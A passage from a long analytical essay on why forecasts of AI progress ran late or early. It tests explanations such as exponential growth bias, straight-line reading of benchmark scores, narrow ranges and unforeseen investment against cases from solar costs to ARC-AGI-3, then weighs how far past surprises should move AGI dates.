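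A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grow as fast as those on METR's test, the gap delays any milestone by 15 months at 89 days per doubling, or by 20 months at Kokotajlo's four months per doubling. An error of that size would be serious in a forecast of 2027 but minor in a forecast of the 2040s. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, but four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend.

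## Why forecasts ran late: explanations tested against the cases

Most checkable forecasts of AI progress since 2021 ran late, and so did most forecasts of solar power. But AI's founders, the makers of driverless cars and the tournament forecasters who expected cheap hydrogen all made forecasts that ran early. An explanation of the late forecasts is more convincing if it doesn't imply that these should have run late too. Psychologists, energy researchers and forecasters have suggested at least six causes, but some of them can explain only why a forecast was far off, not why it was late.

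### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an air-pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked some of them to predict it five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer was about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, report that 90% of participants gave less than half of that, and two thirds less than a tenth.

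Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe such errors with a formula. If a series multiplies by e^*b* each year, people continue it as if it multiplied by α × e^(β*b*). For a perfect extrapolator, α and β both equal 1. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, a person would expect the pollution index to reach only about 400. Showing people a longer series doesn't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

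In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and criticises researchers for citing it without checking. But there is other evidence for the bias. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers about the value of investments and let them use any tools they liked. They estimate that 96% underestimated compound growth and that about a third ignored compounding altogether.

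The bias also appears in people's finances. A 1983 survey asked American households what they would pay in total for $1,000 of furniture bought in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. The most common total was $1,200, which implies a rate of about 35% rather than 20%, because the buyer owes less each month. The most common answer for the rate was 18%. Stango and Zinman found in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* that more than 99% of the wrong answers were too low, and that when the payments implied a rate of 50%, the typical answer was about 30 percentage points too low. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), they report that households with a stronger bias borrow more and save less, even after allowing for many other differences between households.

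Education gives limited protection against exponential growth bias. The least biased households in the 1983 survey were much better educated than the rest, but the furniture question also requires several steps of ordinary arithmetic, and education may have helped with those. Levy and Tasoff found no link between education and accuracy. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics show the bias.

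How a question describes growth matters more. For *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele asked Swiss university students in March 2020 how many people would have a disease after 30 days if 974 had it now. Most of the students studied subjects such as law, medicine and architecture.

| Growth as described to students | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 1 million |
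| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 1 million |
| 9% a day | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,000 |

Logarithmic charts also help people predict exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), people who saw an epidemic on such a chart predicted its size almost correctly when cases grew by about 31% a day, but still underestimated it at faster rates. Many AI forecasters already use doubling times and logarithmic charts, so they should underestimate exponential growth less than the public does.

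The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers on time horizons allow a rough check of whether forecasters extend trends in a straight line. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel answered in spring 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Adding the same number of hours each month would bring it to eight hours around the middle of 2028, the year the superforecasters gave as their median date. They may have reasoned differently, but their answers fit a straight line. The experts' date of 2030 is even later than a straight line through their own numbers would give, so they must have expected a slowdown for some other reason.

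This bias can't explain the forecasts of solar costs, because it leads people to expect a falling quantity to fall too far. If a cost drops from $100 to $90 in a year and keeps falling by $10 a year, it will reach zero after nine more years, but if it keeps falling by 10% a year, it will still be about $35. Levy and Tasoff confirm that biased people expect a shrinking investment to be worth too little. Timmers and Wagenaar found that students continued falling series much more accurately than rising ones, and the best quarter of students got them right. By their fitted figures, the typical student would continue a series falling 10% a year as if it were falling about 13% a year. Forecasters relying on intuition would therefore have expected cheap solar panels slightly too soon. The energy modellers also had computers to do the compounding, and their errors came from inputs such as floor costs.

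### Reading benchmark scores on a straight line

AI benchmarks create a related problem, because a score can't rise above 100%. Under the logistic formula that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, a steady rise in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) by the same factor each year. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1/49 to 1/24. Going from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles them, from 1/9 to 1/4. Going from 10% to 12%, which is also a gain of two percentage points, raises them by less than a quarter.

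Todd says he had not fully appreciated this when he made his early forecasts, and treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%. The table shows how large the resulting error can be for a model that starts at 2% and doubles its odds every six months. The straight-line forecast assumes that the model gains as many percentage points in each later half-year as it did in the first.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
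|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double every six months | 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% |
| Straight line | 2% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 17% |

Near the top of the scale, the same habit makes forecasts too high. The score in the first row rises 27 points in the fourth year. Extending that rise in a straight line would put the score above 100% a year later, but the score would actually reach 95%.

The record partly matches this pattern. Forecasters underestimated progress most on tests that models had barely begun to solve, such as MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath in 2025. Both the AI 2025 survey and the scenario *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where the best models already scored 55% and 72%, respectively, when the forecasters made their predictions. Both overestimates involve the same benchmark, so they may be a coincidence.

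Misreading the scale also can't explain the whole error on MATH. The odds of a correct answer had to double about once for the score to rise from 6.9% to the forecasters' prediction of 12.7%, but nearly four times for it to reach the actual 50.3%. Even someone who converted every score into odds would have needed to expect much faster progress than these forecasters did to predict the actual score.

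### Expecting a fast trend to return to normal

Todd's other mistake was to doubt that a recent speed-up would last. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace of the past year or return to the earlier one, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but the faster one continued. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast for time horizons similarly fell between the old trend and the new one.

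METR's doubling times on its older tasks show how far off this compromise could be. If AI can do a one-hour task today, the long-run doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of 13 hours in two years, and the 109-day doubling time since 2024 gives 104 hours. A forecast halfway between the two growth rates gives 37 hours, which is about a third of the right figure if the faster trend continues and nearly three times the right figure if growth returns to the long-run rate.

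Forecasters have good reasons to expect a fast trend to return to normal. Many things that grow exponentially follow an S-curve and level off, and Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved when they averaged progress over as many as 16 years. The growth in training compute that OpenAI reported in 2018 later slowed. Expecting a slowdown makes a forecast too late only when the fast trend lasts, and nobody can know that beforehand.

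Solar costs fit this explanation poorly. If modellers had simply expected a recent speed-up to end, they would have predicted that costs would fall at the long-run rate of about 10% a year, but their average forecast was a fall of 2.6% a year. Caution about the speed-up can therefore explain only a small part of their error.

### Avoiding forecasts that sound absurd

Ajay Gambhir of Imperial College London attributes late forecasts to fear of embarrassment. In 2021 he told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will drop 80% in ten years. Solar costs fell by that much between 2010 and 2020. Gambhir had compared several 2014 forecasts of offshore wind costs with what followed, and costs had fallen much faster than any of them predicted.

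His comparison shows that forecasters were wrong, but not that they were afraid of ridicule. If fear of ridicule had held them back, people should give bolder forecasts in private than in public. In the available evidence on AI, people who volunteer public predictions instead tend to give earlier dates than those who answer surveys. Tournament forecasters, who had money or a ranking to gain from being right, still predicted that AI progress would come later than it did. They may have privately dismissed extreme answers as absurd, but that is a different explanation from fear of embarrassment in front of colleagues.

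Social pressure can also favour bold predictions, because company leaders need investors and magazines need readers. Editors choosing technologies for a list of breakthroughs are under no pressure to sound cautious. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 technologies that MIT Technology Review had picked as coming breakthroughs and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. Some of the others may need longer, and sales are a demanding test of a breakthrough.

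Gambhir's explanation therefore seems plausible for energy modellers, whose colleagues and government clients expected moderate figures. It may also apply to the biological anchors model, since one reader suspected that Cotra had settled on 2050 because it sounded reasonable. For AI forecasts in general, whether this pressure pushes dates earlier or later depends on the forecaster's audience.

### Ranges that are too narrow

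In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, he asked for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was about what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) found that, whatever the result, at most half of the ranges for this question could contain it, even though readers could have made sure of including it by answering 0% to 100%.

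Readers were overconfident on every question. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others gave ranges for unemployment that left out 4%, roughly its level at the time. On the programming question, some gave upper limits below the score Carlini thought existing models could already reach. The errors went in both directions, with some readers sure that AI would transform everything and others sure that it would do almost nothing.

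When a forecaster's range is too narrow, surprises happen much more often than the forecaster expects. Suppose the forecaster's errors follow a normal curve and the median is right, but the 90% range contains the answer only half the time. Progress so fast that the forecaster gives it a 1% chance will then happen about 17% of the time, and so will progress so slow that the forecaster gives it a 1% chance.

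Epidemics provide a real example. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that experts had expected to be right 75% of the time. COVID-19 infections and deaths were much higher than most experts had predicted. Experts also gave ranges that were too narrow for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, but that outbreak turned out smaller than they predicted.

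Narrow ranges are common in technology forecasts too. Meng and colleagues found them among energy experts, and all 2,905 of the AMPERE projections for solar costs missed the rate at which costs actually fell. Forecasters tend to give wider ranges after hearing about policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology. But participants in the AI 2025 survey gave ranges for AI benchmarks that were about the right width.

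Overconfidence helps explain why forecasters gave some AI achievements only a few per cent chance, but it can't explain why fast progress surprised them so much more often than slow progress. Wider ranges would have given those achievements a higher probability, but the median forecasts would have been just as late.

### Money and effort that past data did not contain

A trend reflects how much effort people put into a technology during the period it covers. If investors then put in far more money, progress can be faster than a careful forecast predicted. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, but it has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. Even someone who expected spending to double every year, and was right about chip prices, would have underestimated the largest run's computing power by a factor of nine after four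 years.

AI revenue has also exceeded most forecasts, including those in the AI 2025 survey and *AI 2027*'s forecast for the largest company. Companies can use that revenue to buy more chips and hire more researchers. Government subsidies gave solar power a similar boost, building up an industry that the energy models had not predicted.

Growth in AI spending was visible before 2022. OpenAI had published a chart of rapidly growing training compute in 2018, so the superforecasters erred partly because they didn't use available data. Cotra allowed for a large rise in spending, but her date was late mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed. More researchers and bigger experiments may have caused some of that improvement, but the measurements don't separate their effect from the effect of better ideas.

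If effort generally grew more than past data implied, extending cost trends across the 53 technologies would have produced forecasts that ran late. Farmer and Lafond found no such bias for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. An unexpected investment boom makes forecasts for a technology run late, and people are more likely to choose such technologies as examples afterwards. Support can also disappear, as it did for General Motors' robotaxis and, more recently, for solar power in China.

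### Whether expertise, skill or a model helps

Knowing about a bias is not enough to avoid it. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, 83% of the students who saw growth rates thought that most of the others would answer too low, yet 90% of that group underestimated the faster outbreak themselves. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he made specific corrections. By the end of 2025, he had stopped projecting scores along a straight line and stopped expecting the old trend to return. However, he is judging his own work over less than a year.

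Subject knowledge helps forecasters somewhat. COVID-19 experts made better predictions about the pandemic than laypeople, including those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI results that later occurred. However, the tournament's experts also expected more change than its superforecasters in hydrogen and carbon capture, and their forecasts there were worse as a result, so in a field that changes rapidly, a tendency to expect rapid change can look like expertise.

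Skill at geopolitical forecasting has done little to keep people from predicting AI advances too late. Superforecasters often start from how rarely dramatic events happen, which works well for wars and elections but badly for a quantity that doubles several times before the question closes. Across the tournament as a whole, however, superforecasters matched the experts.

A model helps when it extends a measured trend. The simple cost models tested by Meng and colleagues beat energy experts, and *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* adds that experts who forecast costs directly do especially poorly with new technologies. But someone still has to choose a model's growth rates and limits, and cautious guesses can produce a later date than simply extending the trend line. The energy models failed for this reason. Cotra's inputs also made her date late, but she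 had published each one, so others could find and replace the inaccurate one.

### The cases compared

The table shows whether each cause explains late and early errors. "Possible" means the cause would push a forecast toward that error, but nobody has shown that it did. A dash means the cause doesn't apply.

| Case | Error | Intuition about growth | Straight-line scores | Return to old trend | Fear of ridicule | Narrow ranges | Unforeseen effort |
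|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar costs, 2010 to 2020 | Late | No | – | Small part | Possible | Yes | Partly |
| Solar installations (IEA) | Late | Possible | – | No | Possible | – | Partly |
| Researchers on open mathematics problems | Late | Possible | – | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2026 | Mostly late | Possible | Yes | Since 2024 | Unlikely | Often | Possible |
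| Superforecasters on training costs | Late | Possible | – | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Yes |
| Biological anchors | Late | No | – | No | Possible | Yes | Small part |
| AI's founders | Early | No | – | No | No | Possible | No |
| Driverless cars and radiologists | Early | No | – | No | No | Possible | No |
| Hydrogen and carbon capture | Early | No | – | No | No | Possible | No |

Only two of the causes make forecasts run late regardless of what happens next. People intuitively underestimate exponential growth, and assuming that scores rise in a straight line makes them underestimate progress while scores are low. Both are mistakes of arithmetic, so a forecaster can correct them. Expecting a return to the old trend makes a forecast late if the speed-up lasts, and early if progress slows by more than the forecaster allowed. Social pressure and unforeseen changes in effort can also make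 forecasts either late or early. Narrow ranges make the error large compared with what the forecaster thought possible, but don't determine its direction.

Narrow ranges are also the only cause that could apply to the forecasts that ran early, but they can't explain why those forecasts erred in that direction. The founders' lack of a measured trend and the slow deployment of driverless cars are better explanations. None of the six causes fully explains why the biological anchors model ran late, because its largest error came from thin evidence on algorithmic progress.

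## Whether early success on tests means AGI will also come early

The record of late forecasts suggests a simple argument for expecting AGI sooner:

1. Most forecasts of measurable AI milestones put them later than they came.
2. AGI forecasts come from the same people and the same methods.
3. AGI forecasts are therefore probably too late as well, and forecasters should move them earlier.

The first premise holds for mathematics and company revenue since 2021, and for most programming tests, but not for driverless cars and AI office workers, which came later than their makers promised.

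The second premise fits the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel best, because its members forecast both benchmark scores and AGI. It doesn't fit the AI Futures Project, which gives some of the earliest AGI dates. Real progress was 65% to 75% as fast as the group's scenario *AI 2027* predicted. Correcting the group's AGI forecasts for that error would lengthen the predicted time to AGI by a third to a half.

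Even the same people may use different methods for the two kinds of forecast. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers in Grace's survey moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years earlier but their forecasts for individual tasks only one year earlier on average, so they can't have derived one from the other. 80,000 Hours also warns that skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to radically new events in the far future. If so, errors in near-term forecasts may not carry over either.

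The conclusion also assumes that forecasters haven't already corrected themselves. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the median was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before. Anyone who now moves the Metaculus date earlier because of the surprises since 2020 is probably counting them twice. The panel gave its 2050 median in spring 2026, when its members could already see that some of their benchmark forecasts had been wrong, but nobody knows how much they allowed for this.

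Moving everyone's date by the same amount also ignores whose forecasts were more accurate. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one in September 2026, an outcome to which the first group had given 2.7 times the probability that the second group did. That is a reason to give the first group's views more weight, but not an overwhelming one.

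### What the tests leave out

AI has improved fastest at tasks that a computer can check, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems provide quick, clear feedback. Real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do the job. Scored milestones have the same weakness as solar power as a model for AGI, because people chose both from among things that improved quickly.

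In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that no benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, so people who expect AI to fully automate it within a few years are extrapolating from their impression of how clever AI seems. He put full automation of remote work about 20 years away and gave it a 30% chance within ten.

Erdil prefers to extrapolate from revenue. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do from home, and assumes that AI would be doing all of this work when its revenue reached that amount. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

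Erdil also expects the last tasks to be automated to need the most computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at open-ended online research. Machines have the smallest advantage at what human brains evolved to do well, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. He therefore thinks AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. The world might have that much in about 20 years.

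Revenue growth has not slowed so far. The leading developers' combined revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. That revenue would have to double another 7.6 times to reach $20 trillion. The table applies Erdil's target to these developers' revenue instead of Nvidia's.

| Growth from July 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion a year |
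|---|---|
| 4.8-fold a year throughout | Late 2029 |
| Doubling every year | Early 2034 |
| 4.8-fold a year at first, with each doubling taking 43% longer than the last | 2041 |

The last row uses the slowdown Erdil found most plausible, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. Even after an extraordinary boom, his method gives a date only a few years before his original 2045. The method's weak point is the slowdown, which he inferred from other industries.

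Erdil has shortened his own forecast considerably. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from November 2023, his median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away. Less than 18 months later, his median on a similar question was 20 years away. *Broad Timelines* still gives his date as 2045 and notes that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later over the same period, bringing the two closer together.

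Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, is far more sceptical, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%, mainly because AI learns so slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II to reach the top league. A human professional needs at most 23 years of play, even on the absurd assumption of 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

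Bouchard argues that more data can't close this gap, because for many skills the data doesn't exist. Therapists, for instance, rarely record their sessions. Jobs, unlike benchmarks, also change, so a worker has to adapt from a few examples.

One of Bouchard's claims has not held up. He wrote in November 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. Little more than a year later, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bouchard used the supposed absence of new ideas as evidence that models can't go much beyond their training data, so a probability as low as 0.1% is now hard to defend. The missing data for jobs such as therapy is still a serious problem.

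### The AAAI survey

A March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) is the usual evidence that most experts share these doubts. The association questioned 475 people for a report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said much the same about language models a month earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

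The 76% is weaker evidence for a late date than it sounds, because the question didn't mention dates. A researcher among the 76% could think that scaling will fail and still expect someone to find a better method by 2035. Developers also don't plan to rely on scaling alone. It isn't clear whether respondents counted training models to reason, which had begun only months before, as a current approach or a new one.

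The 76% also depends on who answered. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, and a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer, and about 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

About 62% of the survey's respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. AI's recent proofs make that look doubtful, at least for mathematics, although mathematicians use symbolic software to check some of them.

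### ARC-AGI-3

Defenders of early dates reply that sceptics keep naming abilities AI lacks, and AI keeps acquiring them. The best recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to be easy for people and hard for AI, and people can solve all of them.

The March figure below comes from ARC Prize's launch paper, and the September results come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November results, which are for GPT-6.2 Astra.

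| Best score | March 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | Under 1% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models | | 99.9% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference to the software around the model, which controls what it can remember. In the standard set-up, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, while the adapted one also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted set-up, even at its lowest reasoning setting, and 35.2% without it. Memory seems to have held Astra back more than its ability to work out the games.

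The different set-ups also make the jump between models easy to exaggerate. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, but only in the standard set-up. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, quotes an estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% in the adapted one. The gain from 30% to 99.9% is still very large.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, had expected AI to master this one in about a year, depending on how hard developers worked on it. Astra took about six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he has moved his AGI forecast earlier as a result. However, his one-year forecast for the test could still turn out right for the standard set-up.

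ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people. It compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, and in the adapted set-up Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This bears directly on Bouchard's argument, since the games test how quickly a player learns something unfamiliar. Astra's training took far more data than a human childhood provides, but once trained, it needed less experience of a new game than people did.

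Most jobs are not like these games, which have fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize says so too, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed, particularly by the compact notation Astra invented to track objects and rules, because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He still expects many failures on open-ended tasks and better results where answers are easy to check.

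Others think AGI is already here, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who announced its arrival on 6 September. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of changing the standard for AGI as well, because several of the ten requirements in a bet he offers look closer to superintelligence. OpenAI's own definition of AGI includes a standard for economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, so whether AGI has arrived remains unsettled even by OpenAI's standard.

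### Small effects on the economy

AI's measured effects on productivity and employment are still small or disputed, though one might expect clearer effects by now if AI were close to doing most jobs. Even for software developers, who use AI more than almost anyone, METR found only a small speed-up in early 2026, though it thought the true figure was higher. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become more impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace people with long timelines predict.

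The usual reply is that firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and that forecasters such as Todd expected this lag. A lag they predicted shouldn't make them move their AGI dates later. It doesn't support earlier dates either, because we would also see small effects if AI lacked some skill that most jobs need.

Revenue is the best evidence that AI is becoming more useful, and it has grown faster than even the optimistic forecasters in the AI 2025 survey expected. But revenue doesn't measure how much work AI replaces, because a product can earn a lot of money without replacing any work, as video games do.

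### Correcting a date

Suppose that past milestones took half the predicted time, as ARC-AGI-3 did by Chollet's reckoning. The panel's median of 2050 is 24 years away, and halving that gives 2038. Toby Ord's median for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines* is also 2038, but he didn't reach it by adjusting other people's forecasts. He argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident, and his 80% range runs from three years to 100.

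The factor of one half is only an example, and a different milestone would give a very different answer. Researchers had in effect predicted that a Millennium Prize solution would take 29 years, and it took 21 months. The same ratio would reduce the 24 years for AGI to about a year and a half.

That ratio also has the same selection problem as the tournament's olympiad question, because only early arrivals have been scored. If someone predicted in 2023 that an event was 24 years away, the forecast can be scored by 2026 only if the event arrives in an eighth of the predicted time or less. Short-range forecasts with fixed deadlines avoid this problem, but we learn less from them about events decades away.

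The correction also shrinks if only part of the path to AGI resembles the milestones. If half of the 24 years is for skills like mathematics and programming, and half is for skills that are hard to score, then halving only the first part gives 6 + 12 = 18 years, or 2044. In the last column of the table, the hard-to-score skills take 50% longer than forecasters expect, as they might if Erdil is right about the last tasks.

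| Share of the wait that resembles past milestones | AGI if the rest takes as long as expected | AGI if the rest takes 50% longer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2038 | 2038 |
| Three quarters | 2041 | 2044 |
| Half | 2044 | 2050 |
| A quarter | 2047 | 2056 |
| None | 2050 | 2062 |

If the split is even, a moderate delay on the hard part cancels the whole correction. Nobody has a good way to measure the split, so people who agree about every past forecast can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

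The table assumes that researchers finish one part before they start the other. In practice they work on both at once, so AGI arrives only when the slower part is finished. If mathematics and programming needed 15 years and everything else needed 24, halving the 15 wouldn't make AGI arrive any sooner.

Early success on tests would help bring AGI sooner only if AI that is good at mathematics and programming sped up research on everything else. Erdil doubts this, because researchers also need data and computing power for experiments. In 2025 he gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade without much growth in the supply of chips. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. But that estimate was for well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether AI is also speeding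 up progress on skills that are hard to score.
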